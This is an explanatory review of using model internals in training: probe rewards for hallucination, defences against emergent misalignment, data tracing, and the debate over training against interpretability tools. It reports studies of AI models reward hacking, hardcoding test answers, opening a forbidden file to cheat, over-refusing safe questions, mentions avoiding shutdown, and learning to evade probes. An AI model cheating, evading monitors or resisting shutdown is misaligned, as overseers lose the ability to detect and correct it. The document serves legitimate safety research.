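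However, the test had little ability to detect damage to the probe. A single intervention from the trained model, with no probe choosing it, already resolved 52 percent of errors, so even a probe that had stopped working altogether might have lowered the result by only about three points. Selection made more difference to the share of errors that Gemma fixed outright, which was 17 percent without it and 23 percent with it. But part of that gain may come from the vote between correcting and retracting, which does not use the probe scores.

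The test also depends only on how a probe ranks interventions on the same claim, so, like AUROC, it would miss a uniform drop in the scores.

The hallucination monitor provides firmer evidence, because it must read the trained model's activations whenever the system runs. It caught 62 percent of the original Gemma's hallucinations and 61 percent of the trained model's, with about as many false alarms for each. Gemini identified the hallucinations in both cases using web searches, so the comparison does not rely on the probes.

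Neither result shows that a probe stays accurate when a model is trained against it. The monitor's output never affected the reward, and the reward probes were never run on the model being trained. The reward therefore gave no incentive to change the representations that these probes use, and any change would have been a side effect.

### A probe or a reward model

A conventional reward model already resembles a probe on the final layer, as Nanda notes. To build one, developers replace a language model's output layer with a layer that produces a single score, then train the model to predict which responses people prefer. Goodfire's probes also use a language model's activations to score text, but the activations come from the middle layers and the labels come from a fact-checker.

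The resemblance can be even closer. According to the forum post *mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for rl*, earlier researchers trained a linear layer on sparse autoencoder features to predict preferences, then froze it and used it as a reward model.

Goodfire's method trains on internals, since activations help decide how the weights change. But those activations come from a frozen copy of the model, and the trained model can influence them only through its text. Describing the experiment as optimising against the model's internals is therefore misleading. The objection that training will teach a model to change its representations so that a probe can't read them applies much more directly to a penalty on the model's own activations.

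As with other reward models, a model trained against a probe can learn to write text that scores well without being good. *Features as Rewards* argues that this should happen less with probes. A conventional reward model has billions of adjustable weights and can fit its training labels in many ways, some of which fail on new text. A small probe can fit them in fewer ways because it must use features that the language model already has. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the probe with a conventional reward model trained on the same labels.

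Goodfire compared a probe with Gemma's own written judgment. When Gemma graded its 256 attempted interventions from 1 to 10 and the system chose the one with the highest grade, it resolved 22 percent of detected hallucinations, compared with 34 percent for the probes. In an earlier version of the experiment, training on Gemma's written grades made the model hallucinate more. Gemma's activations evidently contain information about the quality of an intervention that its written grades do not.

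*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar advantage on science questions. Training with rewards from a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model produced a better model than training with rewards from a larger judge that wrote out its verdicts. Probes on larger models were less useful as rewards, possibly because they gave many responses almost the same high score, which did little to distinguish better responses from worse ones.

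### What can still go wrong

Because a frozen probe doesn't change during training, its mistakes remain, and reinforcement learning is good at exploiting them. If the correction probe overrated any correction that contained a precise date, for example, Gemma could learn to invent dates. In Goodfire's run, the share of detected errors that Gemma resolved, as graded by Gemini, roughly tripled by the end of training despite large swings, which suggests that Gemma was not mainly exploiting the probe's mistakes. But Gemini also labelled the examples used to train the probes. If it tends to accept a certain kind of false correction, the probes will have learned to accept it too, and the final evaluation would count it as a success. The team checked more than 500 examples by hand with its own web searches, which should have caught any common error of this sort.

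Wong and colleagues show why a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to this risk. They made artificial monitors by taking correct labels and flipping some at random. Those that were 70 or 90 percent accurate prevented cheating at least as well as real probes and language-model judges with equal or higher accuracy. A model can learn to exploit a monitor's errors only if they follow a pattern, which random errors do not.

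They also tested a task much closer to Goodfire's, in which a model wrote short biographies and earned more reward for including more facts. The model learned to make facts up. Their probe caught 68 percent of hallucinations in its training data but only about 30 percent of those that emerged as the model learned to do this. An improved version of the probe intervention cut hallucination by only about 9 percent, while an improved language-model judge cut it by 86 percent.

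Wong and colleagues ran their probe on the model being trained, so using a frozen copy might have worked somewhat better. The difference in reward probably matters more, because the biography task rewarded invented facts, whereas Gemma gained nothing by hallucinating in Goodfire's experiment. A developer who adds a probe reward to a task that already rewards false detail should expect results closer to those of Wong and colleagues.

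Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the Gemma experiment by December 2026. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) applies a similar method to a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. It also freezes the component that computes the reward, so the scores keep the same meaning as the model changes. The main follow-up comes from Goodfire itself and covers other behaviours.

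In that work, Fel and colleagues used a task in which cheating did increase the reward. A model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, which it could find in a file it had been instructed not to open. Within ten updates, ordinary training raised the share of attempts in which the model opened the file from about 15 percent to 100 percent. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward nearly eliminated this behavior, and the model then solved 96 to 98 percent of the puzzles honestly. It could earn full reward without cheating because the target was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt. In the biography task, the model had no equally rewarding alternative to making things up.

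The original probe's accuracy on the trained model, averaged over forbidden and permitted actions, fell from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90 in all the versions that blocked the gradient, including the one with a frozen reader. It fell to 0.57 when the gradient was not blocked. A retrained probe scored at least 0.97 in every case.

Using a frozen copy of the model to compute the reward also does not stop the text from getting worse. In the harmfulness experiment, this reward cut the average harmfulness score from about 0.70 to 0.01, but the models then refused 14 to 20 percent of safe questions that sounded dangerous. With longer training, their answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the probe rated as harmless. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that Gemma also became incoherent when the team trained it too hard, before it had found a way to fool the probe.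 The team saw this in the text and stopped training. It could also check Gemma's claims against the web at any point. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said in the same interview that he would not currently recommend using these techniques to make a model less deceptive.

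## Changing what a model learns from its data: ablation, steering and data tracing

A probe-based reward or penalty changes the score that training optimizes. Developers can instead keep the original task and influence which of several possible lessons a model learns from its data. Researchers have tested this mostly on a failure in which a model learns a much broader lesson than its training examples contain.

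### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to answer programming requests with insecure code and not warn the user. The models also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow bad behavior makes a model misbehave broadly.

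Other narrow datasets have the same effect. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, each on 5,400 examples of one kind. A language-model judge rated 0.08 percent of the model's answers to general questions as misaligned before fine-tuning, 4 percent after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 20 to 26 percent after fine-tuning on subtly bad legal, medical or security advice.

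A model trained on examples of bad legal advice could learn just to give bad legal advice, or it could become malicious in general, which would also produce bad legal advice. Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence that the general lesson is easier to learn, because it takes a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. If so, a developer may only need to prevent the model from learning the general lesson, since the narrow one fits the same data.

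### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning does this by deleting the unwanted concept from the model's activations while the model trains. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, among them Neel Nanda, introduced it in 2025. The developer first finds candidate directions in the activations, for example with a sparse autoencoder, and then interprets them to decide which are unwanted. During fine-tuning, each activation h loses its component along an unwanted direction v of length 1:

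h′ = h − (h · v)v

If v points along the first axis, for example, (3, 5) becomes (0, 5). The gradient along v also disappears, so strengthening the concept there doesn't reduce the training loss. After fine-tuning, the developer runs the model without deleting the concept.

A small calculation shows why this can work. Let n be the strength of a narrow habit of writing insecure code, and g the strength of general malice. Both start at 0, and the model fits the training examples perfectly when n + 3g = 1. The factor of 3 reflects the assumption that general malice is the easier way to fit them. Gradient descent changes g three times as fast as n and stops at n = 0.1 and g = 0.3, so malice accounts for nine tenths of the fit. If the developer deletes g during training, the model ends at n = 1 and g = 0, so it writes insecure code just as reliably but has no general malice.

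*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the original study reduced misaligned answers roughly tenfold on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, with a favourable trade-off against performance on the intended task. It adds that nobody had shown whether the method works across a wider range of models, and proposes stopping fine-tuning earlier as a baseline that needs no access to the weights.

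A later comparison was less favourable to ablation. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used nine tests in which the training data teach a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one, the examples give harmful advice about extreme sports, all in French, and the model should ideally learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. A method that merely prevents learning therefore scores badly. Averaged over the nine tests, concept ablation fell short of the best trade-offs between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one, but the uncertainty was large and the researchers used an adapted version of ablation.

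### Adding a trait so that the model does not learn it

Preventative steering does the opposite by adding the unwanted trait during training. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed it in Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. To find the vector for evil, the developer has the model answer the same questions under two instructions, one to be evil and one to be helpful. A language-model judge discards answers that did not follow the instruction. The persona vector e is the average activation over the evil answers minus the average over the helpful ones.

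During fine-tuning, the developer adds αe to each activation h at a chosen layer, where α sets the strength, and stops adding it afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the model can then fit the data without shifting in that direction. In the calculation above, if steering adds 1/3 to g, the examples already fit, so training leaves both n and g at 0. Once the steering stops, the model has neither the malice nor the narrow habit.

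Kaczér and colleagues found signs of both effects. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers Qwen2.5-7B gave to general questions and to new questions on the subject it was trained on. "Added data" refers to a rival method that does not change the activations.

| Training data | General, no defence | General, steering | General, added data | Narrow, no defence | Narrow, steering | Narrow, added data |
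| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 51.3 | 52.8 |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 29.7 | 52.4 |
| Bad security advice | 26.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 18.2 |

Steering reduced misalignment on general questions by an average of 97 percent. On three of the four datasets, it also kept the model from learning much of the narrow behaviour, which stands in for the intended task here, though few developers would want it. The test is demanding because this task resembles the trait that steering suppresses.

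Steering interfered much less with learning harmless tasks. The model learned arithmetic with swapped symbols about as well with steering as without it, and it answered 49 percent of questions in Faroese correctly, compared with 42 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. But the method failed in reinforcement learning. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66 to 91 percent on math problems without steering. It stayed at 66 percent with weak steering and dropped to 38 percent at the strength used in the other tests. A likely reason is that the model writes its own answers in reinforcement learning, and steering makes them worse.

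A developer could instead steer the model away from the trait after training. Kaczér and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues that reduced misalignment by about 85 percent this way. That is less than the 97 percent for preventative steering, but the models and tests differed, so the gap may have other causes. Steering after training also leaves the misaligned weights in place, and the developer has to apply it whenever the model runs.

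The alternative method in the table adds ordinary questions and answers to the training data, equal in number to 5 percent of the original examples. Kaczér and colleagues chose answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did. Adding them lowered general misalignment by 94 percent and preserved the narrow behaviour, though it produced more incoherent answers than steering did. It was the better method for a developer who wants to keep the narrow behaviour, and it requires no interpretability.

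However, standard test questions may make such mixtures look safer than they are. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with randomly chosen harmless conversations, and the model learned to misbehave in situations that resembled its training. Fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned, even when code made up 90 percent of the data. When the researchers told the model to format its answers as Python strings, the rate rose to 25 percent, and it was still 22 percent when code made up only 20 percent of the data.

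The same thing happened after inoculation prompting, which explicitly requests the bad behaviour in the training prompts. Later prompts that resembled the training instruction could bring the behaviour back, even if their meaning was the opposite. Dubiński and colleagues did not test concept ablation, preventative steering or carefully selected data. One advantage of steering over inoculation prompting is that users cannot accidentally type a steering vector into a prompt.

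Riché and colleagues tried to keep this advantage without finding a direction. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, only on examples of the unwanted trait. They then froze it, trained a second adapter alongside it on the real task, and discarded the first. In three tests where inoculation prompting left hidden triggers, they found no new triggers when they used the basic form of this method.

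The adapter also worked for traits that no prompt could bring out, such as the ability to write in a cipher the model did not yet know. An adapter with random weights had little effect, so the benefit came from supplying the trait. A developer with examples of a trait can therefore apply the same principle as preventative steering without knowing how the model represents the trait.

### When the model relearns the concept elsewhere

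In concept ablation, the developer removes particular directions, but the model may be able to represent the same concept along others. The calculation with n and g did not account for this weakness.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) studied this in *BLOCK-EM*, using a penalty instead of ablation. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with a misaligned copy and, from the sparse autoencoder features that differed, kept 20 that could produce misalignment in the normal model and reduce it in the misaligned one. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty to the loss whenever one of these features moved further in the harmful direction than in a frozen copy of the original model.

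After one pass through the data, the penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93 percent across six datasets. The narrow behaviour fell by only 4 percent, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. But with longer training, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then investigated how misalignment had returned despite the penalty on features at layer 20. It still returned when they froze all the later layers, so it could return without changes to those layers. Replacing the activations at layer 20 with those of the original model eliminated the misalignment, so the harmful signal was already present there. A new search of that layer found other features that could produce misalignment, and penalising these as well kept it lower. Training had therefore replaced the features on the original list with others, but the autoencoder could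 still identify them.

*Cyclic Ablation* (2025) describes a similar problem in an experiment that alternated between removing deception features and training the model adversarially. Deception could shift to features that the researchers had already counted as removed, which made their deception score misleadingly low until they corrected for it.

We can extend the earlier calculation to show when removal works. Suppose the developer deletes g but misses a second direction for malice, with strength m, and the examples fit when n + km = 1, where n is the strength of the narrow habit. Under gradient descent, the missed direction then supplies k²/(1 + k²) of the fit. That share is 80 percent when k = 2, so most of the malice returns, and 20 percent when k = 0.5. If the data rule out the narrow habit, n stays at 0 and malice supplies the whole fit, however small k is.

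Removing a concept therefore lasts only if an acceptable solution fits the data about as well as the unwanted one and is at least as easy to learn as any remaining version of the unwanted concept. The small network from which Fel and colleagues kept deleting a concept did not meet the first condition, because its task required that concept. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* likewise warns against fighting gradient descent by deleting a concept that the data require, such as imitating a pirate when every answer in a math dataset does so.

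In the experiment by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, misalignment came back even though a narrow solution was available throughout. Long training probably gives even a small remaining advantage time to take effect. A good result after one pass through the data is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave after ten, and a developer has to keep testing behaviour that the training data do not cover.

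Steering can also damage the direction it uses. Bhalla and colleagues used steering to make models learn to refuse harmful requests more than the training data supported. In the finished models, the original refusal direction had less effect on behaviour, and a newly computed one recovered only part of the lost effect. The researchers got better results by steering towards refusal on the rejected answers, some of which were refusals. Steering then accounted for those refusals, so training put less pressure on the model to stop refusing.

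Gradient routing lets a model learn a concept but directs that learning to a chosen part of the network. The method, from *Gradient Routing* (2024), multiplies gradients by masks that depend on the training example. A mask value of 1 lets the example change a weight, and 0 prevents it. A developer could let texts about dangerous biology update only one part of a network and then delete that part.

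*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a newer variant by removing knowledge of biology that a model had learned from Wikipedia. The method gave a better trade-off between forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge than leaving the biology articles out of training, and it tolerated labelling errors. In a separate bilingual test, little information from texts the labels had missed ended up outside the designated part of the model. The method needs extra compute. Because it relies on labels for the data, training does not use a detector's reading that the model could learn to evade.

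### Tracing behaviour to the training data

To steer a model away from evil, a developer has to suspect in advance that the data might teach it. Goodfire looked for effects of the data that nobody had suspected, using training materials from Ai2, a research institute that publishes its Olmo language models with their data, training recipes and intermediate versions. Ai2 described the collaboration in September 2026, three months after Goodfire published the results.

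The main dataset, Dolci, has about 260,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, according to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*. Developers use it for DPO, the method that makes preferred answers more probable. Bhalla and colleagues predicted the effects before running DPO, mostly on a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that they had first fine-tuned on Ai2's example answers. Their procedure for finding patterns across the dataset works as follows:

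1. The model reads every pair of answers, and a sparse autoencoder records which features are active in each.
2. A program groups features that tend to occur together, and groups pairs of answers that cover similar subjects.
3. For each subject, it calculates how much more often a group of features appears in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and compares this with the rest of the dataset.
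4. It repeats the calculation on two halves of the data and drops differences that point in opposite directions.
5. A language model describes each group, and people examine the results and the underlying examples.

The researchers then ran DPO and measured how the features in the model's answers had changed. The predictions accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9). A second procedure, which looks for effects limited to particular kinds of prompt, had an R² of only 0.58. Many of those kinds of prompt made up about 0.1 percent of the data, too little to have a clear effect on the model.

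Both figures rely on the same autoencoder to make the predictions and measure the outcome, so they leave out any changes it doesn't capture. Standard safety benchmarks provided an independent check on one prediction. The analysis had found examples in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request, often because the request was set in a fictional world, while the rejected answer refused. After DPO, the model complied with more harmful requests, although its general abilities had improved.

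Some of the other discoveries would have been hard to anticipate. The dataset taught the model to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics, though general tests of flattery showed little change. It also taught the model to add links to answers on sensitive subjects, and nearly all of these links were invented. One group of examples rewarded stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Developers are unlikely to test for such stories, but the model wrote them readily after DPO.

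Predicting the size of a change is harder than predicting its direction. *From Data to Behavior* (2026), which describes another method for forecasting the effects of training, correctly predicted that Qwen2.5-32B would acquire a planted behaviour. It predicted a rate of 23 percent, but the rate after training was 63 percent.

### Repairing the data

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) had earlier traced a similar fault in OLMo 2 7B to individual examples. DPO had made the model comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit, though it still refused them without the instruction.

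For 150 such requests, they recorded the pre-DPO model's average activation on the new harmful answer and on the old refusal. The average difference between the two gave them a direction for the fault. They computed the same difference for the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 training pairs, ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched this direction, and retrained the model on altered data.

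Removing the 30,000 closest matches, about 8 percent of the data, reduced harmful answers by 63 percent without hurting scores for math, following instructions or answering harmless requests. Keeping those pairs but swapping their preferred and rejected labels reduced harmful answers by 78 percent, with a small loss in math. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and removing those written by the four worst models reduced harmful answers by 84 percent.

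The ranking also beat a language-model judge and a gradient-based method when the researchers removed this many examples, although both of those methods did better when the smallest number was removed. Once the researchers had built the probe, which reads activations, ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $500 for the judge and $320 for the gradient method. DeepMind's team recommends this kind of comparison with simpler methods.

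Editing the data puts no direct pressure on the model's internals. Mowshowitz's concern about indirect pressure still applies, but the developer can retrain from the same starting point and compare the two models using tests that don't depend on the tool.

In the later study, however, Bhalla and colleagues found that subtracting a score based on the model's internals from the reward worked better than editing the data. On four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. A stronger reward term can teach more refusal than the data contain, which filtering cannot do because it only removes lessons from the data. The improvement came from training on the model's internals, so it carries the risks of that approach.

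Several faults persisted whichever method the researchers used. The best repair reduced the invented links but did not return them to their earlier level. The improvements on flattery about physics and on fan fiction were too small to distinguish from chance. Filtering out the fan fiction examples was not enough, perhaps because the previous stage of training included more of them. Removing examples may change little if the model can learn nearly the same behavior from other data.

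The repairs could also affect more than their target. When the researchers tried to reduce one formatting habit, such as bold text, the model often also used fewer tables and emojis. Linear probes seemed to detect a general style rather than the specific habit. Autoencoder features were more selective but removed less of the habit.

### What people have to decide

The methods differ in how much a person has to understand about the model before using them.

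| Method | What people provide | What software can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concept ablation | An interpretation of candidate directions in each model, and a choice of which to remove | Find the candidates and delete the chosen ones |
| Preventative steering | A description of the trait and a steering strength | Find the direction |
| Penalty on harmful features | Test questions and a misaligned copy of the model | Select the features by experiment |
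| Gradient routing | A decision about which data to confine, and where | Apply the masks |
| Data tracing | A judgement about which predicted changes are unwanted | Group, rank and describe the examples |

Concept ablation requires the most human work, because someone has to interpret the directions again for every new model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu show that experiments can replace much of this work. Their software selected features by testing how each one affected the model's behaviour, with a language model judging the results. Penalising random features did not work, and choosing features only because they had changed during training was less effective. The software therefore had to identify which features caused the behaviour, but it could do this without anyone interpreting them.

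Data tracing depends more on people's values than on their understanding of the network. Goodfire's viewer shows the size of each difference between preferred and rejected answers and whether it appears in both halves of the data, but not whether it is desirable. One of the five pairs that Xiao and Aranguri's probe ranked highest contains a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. Swapping the labels on that pair teaches the model to refuse such requests, and developers would disagree about whether that is an improvement.

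## Goodfire's plan to steer training, and the dispute over it

Data tracing lets a developer decide, before training starts, which lessons to remove from a dataset. In February 2026, Tom McGrath of Goodfire proposed making these decisions during training, for each training example. His essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* is the fullest published case for interpretability as a training tool.

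McGrath objects that developers find out what a model has learned only after training it. They test it, adjust the data or the reward, and train again, hoping that their tests catch everything they care about. Engineers call a system open-loop if it acts without measuring its results, like a heater controlled by a timer rather than a thermostat. McGrath wants interpretability to supply the missing measurement, so that developers can see what an example is about to teach the model and change that before updating the weights. Goodfire calls this intentional design. McGrath expects most of the early benefit in post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict large amounts of text, because by then the model has formed most of the concepts that interpretability tools can label.

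### Splitting an update into labelled features

The essay's example is a text in which a model does basic math while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at math, and also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. Goodfire divided the effect of one such text among the features of a sparse autoencoder:

1. The model reads the text, and the autoencoder records how active each feature is at each token.
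2. The training algorithm computes the gradient at each token, here meaning how the loss would change if the activation moved slightly.
3. For each feature, a program takes the inner product of this gradient with the feature's direction. The result is the change in loss from moving the activation along that direction.
4. The program multiplies the result by the feature's activity at that token, then averages over the text.

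As a formula, the score of feature i is

s_i = (1/T) · Σ a_i(t) · (g(t) · d_i)

where T is the number of tokens, a_i(t) is the feature's activity at token t, g(t) is the gradient there and d_i is the feature's direction. Suppose a text has two tokens, the pirate feature has activity 2 and 4, and the inner products are −0.3 and −0.1. The score is then (−0.6 − 0.4)/2 = −0.5. It is negative, so a stronger pirate feature would lower the loss, and training will push the model that way.

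Each feature has a written label, so the scores can be read as a list of what the text teaches. The pirate text also strengthened features for encouraging language and for "transitional phrases beginning with So", which have little to do with math.

McGrath calls the method somewhat hacky, and the formula shows one reason. A feature that is inactive throughout the text scores zero, even if the gradient would strongly increase its activation. The list therefore covers concepts the model already uses when it reads the text, and could miss one that training would introduce. That would be a serious gap in a case like emergent misalignment, if general malice is barely active while the model reads insecure code. The scores also depend on the autoencoder having found the right features, and the tests on artificial data give reason to doubt that it has.

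### Feedback in words

A developer could use such a list to let the model learn the math without the pirate speech. McGrath's essay describes someone telling the model, "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate." Software would match the sentence to the labels and remove the corresponding part of the update. It might also reverse that part, so that training on pirate speech would teach the model to avoid it.

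McGrath argues for this on the grounds that ordinary training discards most of the information feedback could provide. A label that marks the better of two answers carries at most one bit, while a written comment can specify what was wrong and why. Ordinary training also applies that limited information to everything that distinguishes the answers. If software could tie the comment to particular features, training would change only those.

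The comments could also come from a language model. McGrath imagines one with a written constitution that monitors what is learned from every example and decides what the trained model should generalise. Anthropic's existing method, Constitutional AI, also has a model apply written principles, but it applies them to answers, whereas in McGrath's version it would use them to control the training update.

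He concedes that there are easier ways to keep a model from learning the pirate dialect, such as writing pairs of solutions with and without it and running DPO. But he thinks intentional design has the advantage of needing no extra data and being able to treat each example separately. The essay doesn't report a model that learned the math without the dialect. The example demonstrates a way to describe an update, which is easier than editing one.

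### The algorithms Goodfire disclosed

Simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient would fight gradient descent, which McGrath warns against. He writes that some algorithms let a developer choose without a fight, but he does not name them. He lists four influences: concept ablation fine-tuning, preventative steering, gradient routing and patterning, a method for working out what training data would produce a desired kind of generalisation.

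He describes only one method, a reward from a probe on a frozen copy of the model, which Goodfire used to reduce hallucinations. He also says, without giving details, that the company had found ways to modify the flow of gradients that training had not yet got around. At the time, its techniques could handle selective learning, unlearning, faster generalisation and rewiring small circuits.

Goodfire has since published more work, including the penalty on a model's reliance on a concept and the analysis of Ai2's training data. A developer picks a concept in the first and examines a dataset in the second, but neither yet turns a comment on one example into an edited update. McGrath names several obstacles. A feature's meaning can change as the model trains, which makes its label outdated. Some concepts may follow curved shapes in the activations that no single direction captures. Long reinforcement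 learning runs also produce far more text than current tools can interpret.

He thinks the attempt is worthwhile partly because it would give interpretability a measure of progress. In his view, most proposed benchmarks measure something with no clear link to an outcome anyone wants. With training, developers can test directly whether the tools can make it produce the intended result, and they can start with broad traits such as caution or verbosity before trying anything subtle.

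This is the usefulness standard applied to training, and it needs the comparison with simpler methods that DeepMind's team insists on. When Kaczér and colleagues tried to prevent emergent misalignment, adding a few well-chosen ordinary answers to the data worked almost as well as steering. Had they tested only steering, a good result would have been little evidence that interpretability was necessary.

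### What the labels miss

Critics answered that choosing among labelled features works only if the labels cover everything, and one compared the essay to a very clever design for a perpetual motion machine. Suppose the labels account for 80 percent of an update, and the developer removes the pirate speech from that portion. The other 20 percent still pushes the model towards pirate speech, because every training text rewards it. Over thousands of updates, training can rebuild the dialect in the unlabelled portion, and the labels would then understate how much of it the model has learned.

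McGrath replies that the details of a method matter, and that the hallucination reward held up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. But that experiment is weak evidence against the critics, because its reward created no incentive for the model to change its activations. The critics' prediction fits Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment, in which they penalised 20 harmful features and the model came to use others after long training. It fits less well when the model could just as easily learn something from the data that the developer is happy with.

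Nanda, who helped to develop concept ablation fine-tuning, defended the research without endorsing its use on leading models. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he argues that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and that researchers need experiments to find out which proxies fail under optimisation pressure. He adds that some goals may be much easier to specify through a model's internals than through its behaviour, such as rewarding it for doing something for the right reasons or penalising it for behaving well only because it has detected that it is being observed.

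He worries most about a tool that developers retrain regularly, say every 100 steps, because the model's concepts could become hard to probe at all. He thinks developers can probably fit a new probe after training against a frozen one. Libon and colleagues did not see the damage he fears, but their runs put limited pressure on the model.

He also thinks the risk depends on the purpose of the training. He sees little danger in using a model's internals to stop it from filling its code with needless error handling, or to adapt it to a user's language and culture. Using them to prevent reward hacking is riskier, because the same training might damage the features that reveal deception in general.

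Bronson Schoen objected to the comparison with ordinary proxies, in a comment that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the reasoning that led to it, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the activations. After training on the activations, there is nothing further upstream to check. Schoen also thought the burden of proof would be misplaced, because AI companies tend to assume that a useful method causes no obfuscation until someone proves that it does. A technique that seemed to stop reward hacking would therefore go into use without a held-out detector that anyone could trust.

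Nanda replied that internals offer more than one check. If linear probes fail, nonlinear ones may work, and training that ruins the probe for one concept may leave probes for other concepts intact. He thought obfuscation would be easy enough to demonstrate that he would probably give the job to a student. To make companies care, he said, researchers would also need to show that the damaged tool had been doing something important. Apart from probes that detect misuse, he did not think anyone had yet shown this for model internals.

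An experiment in *The Obfuscation Atlas* complicates both positions. Its models learned to write Python functions and could see the test that would score their code. Because of a penalty on length, hardcoding the expected answer earned the highest reward. General deception probes had an AUROC of about 0.99 before training and between 0.38 and 0.66 afterwards, even though the training used no probes. The models also became more likely to describe hardcoding as acceptable. A new probe fitted to this task still detected the hardcoding perfectly. Keeping a tool out of training therefore does not guarantee that it will stay accurate, and developers have to retest it whether or not they use it in training.

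### A reward that reads beliefs

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, agrees with the critics about language models. He thinks using an interpretability tool's output to train these models is almost certainly a very bad idea. But in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026), he argues that the human brain already does something similar.

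His example is compassion. A person feels bad on learning that a friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear the friend. Some innate part of the brain must therefore respond to a belief, which is a pattern inside the person's learned world model. In effect, it reads that model to produce a reward.

This does not quickly teach people to hide their beliefs from their own compassion, which Byrnes attributes to the separation of beliefs from desires. Beliefs change when predictions turn out wrong, while desires change in response to reward. As a simplification, he treats a desire as a weighted sum over beliefs, which gives each thought or plan a positive or negative score. The innate reward adjusts the weights but not the beliefs. Someone who hates the thought of a friend's pain therefore comes to want to prevent it, but still believes the friend is in pain when there is evidence of it.

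A language model stores its knowledge and behavioral tendencies in the same weights, so a reward based on a probe can change the activations that the probe reads. Byrnes's design would stop the reward from changing them directly, as Goodfire's frozen copy does. Unlike the frozen copy, though, the beliefs in his design keep changing as predictions improve, so the probe could still go out of date.

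Byrnes first wrote that his arrangement creates no gradient that directly undermines the interpretability tool, but on February 13 he corrected this as oversimplified. A system might already have two deceptive plans, one that sets off a deception probe and one that does not. Nothing in the design would create the undetected plan, but if the system happens to try it, the reward will make it more common. The system might also learn to evade the probe gradually, if plans that partly evade it earn slightly more reward than plans that don't. The same selection favoured the undetected cheats in the chain-of-thought experiment, and separating beliefs from desires does not remove it.

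He also doesn't think the arrangement is reliable in people. Some find their innate reaction to eye contact so intense that they learn to avoid triggering it, and their beliefs about what others feel stay accurate but no longer produce the reaction.

It is also unclear how to build the separation. A commenter on the post suggested using gradient routing so that rewards from the probe update only the weights responsible for desires. Nobody knows whether a language model has such weights, or whether developers could create them without making the model less capable.

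### Whether a fault is easier to drop or to disguise

Another argument is that training against a feature should be safe if disguising the feature is harder for the model than giving up the fault. If a model avoids being shut down because this serves all its other goals, the behaviour would be hard to train away, and a simple linear probe would be easy to evade. A shortcut that the model picked up early and does not need is a better target, especially if the tool measures something the model uses throughout its reasoning.

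A calculation shows how the two costs interact. Suppose that a cheat earns a reward of 1, honest work earns h on average, and the developer subtracts λ whenever a probe catches cheating, which happens with probability d. Cheating earns 1 − λd on average, so honest work pays better when

d > (1 − h) / λ

If honest work earns 0.9 and the penalty is 0.5, the model has to get detection below 20 percent before cheating earns more than honest work. If honest work earns only 0.3, the threshold is 140 percent, so cheating earns more even when the probe catches every case. Raising the penalty to 2 lowers the threshold to 35 percent. With a larger penalty, the probe can miss more cases before cheating earns more, but the penalty does not help against a model that can easily reduce detection to almost nothing.

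The experiments broadly follow this pattern. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a large enough detector penalty and a strong penalty on drift from the starting model together produced honest models that passed as many tests as models with no opportunity to cheat. In *RL-Obfuscation*, by contrast, Gupta and Jenner rewarded a model for harmful answers that a probe failed to detect, so honest behaviour could not earn the reward. The model learned to evade the probe. About 30 percent of the effect remained when they ran identical answers through the original and the trained model. Training had therefore changed the activations as well as the wording, although no gradient had passed through the probe.

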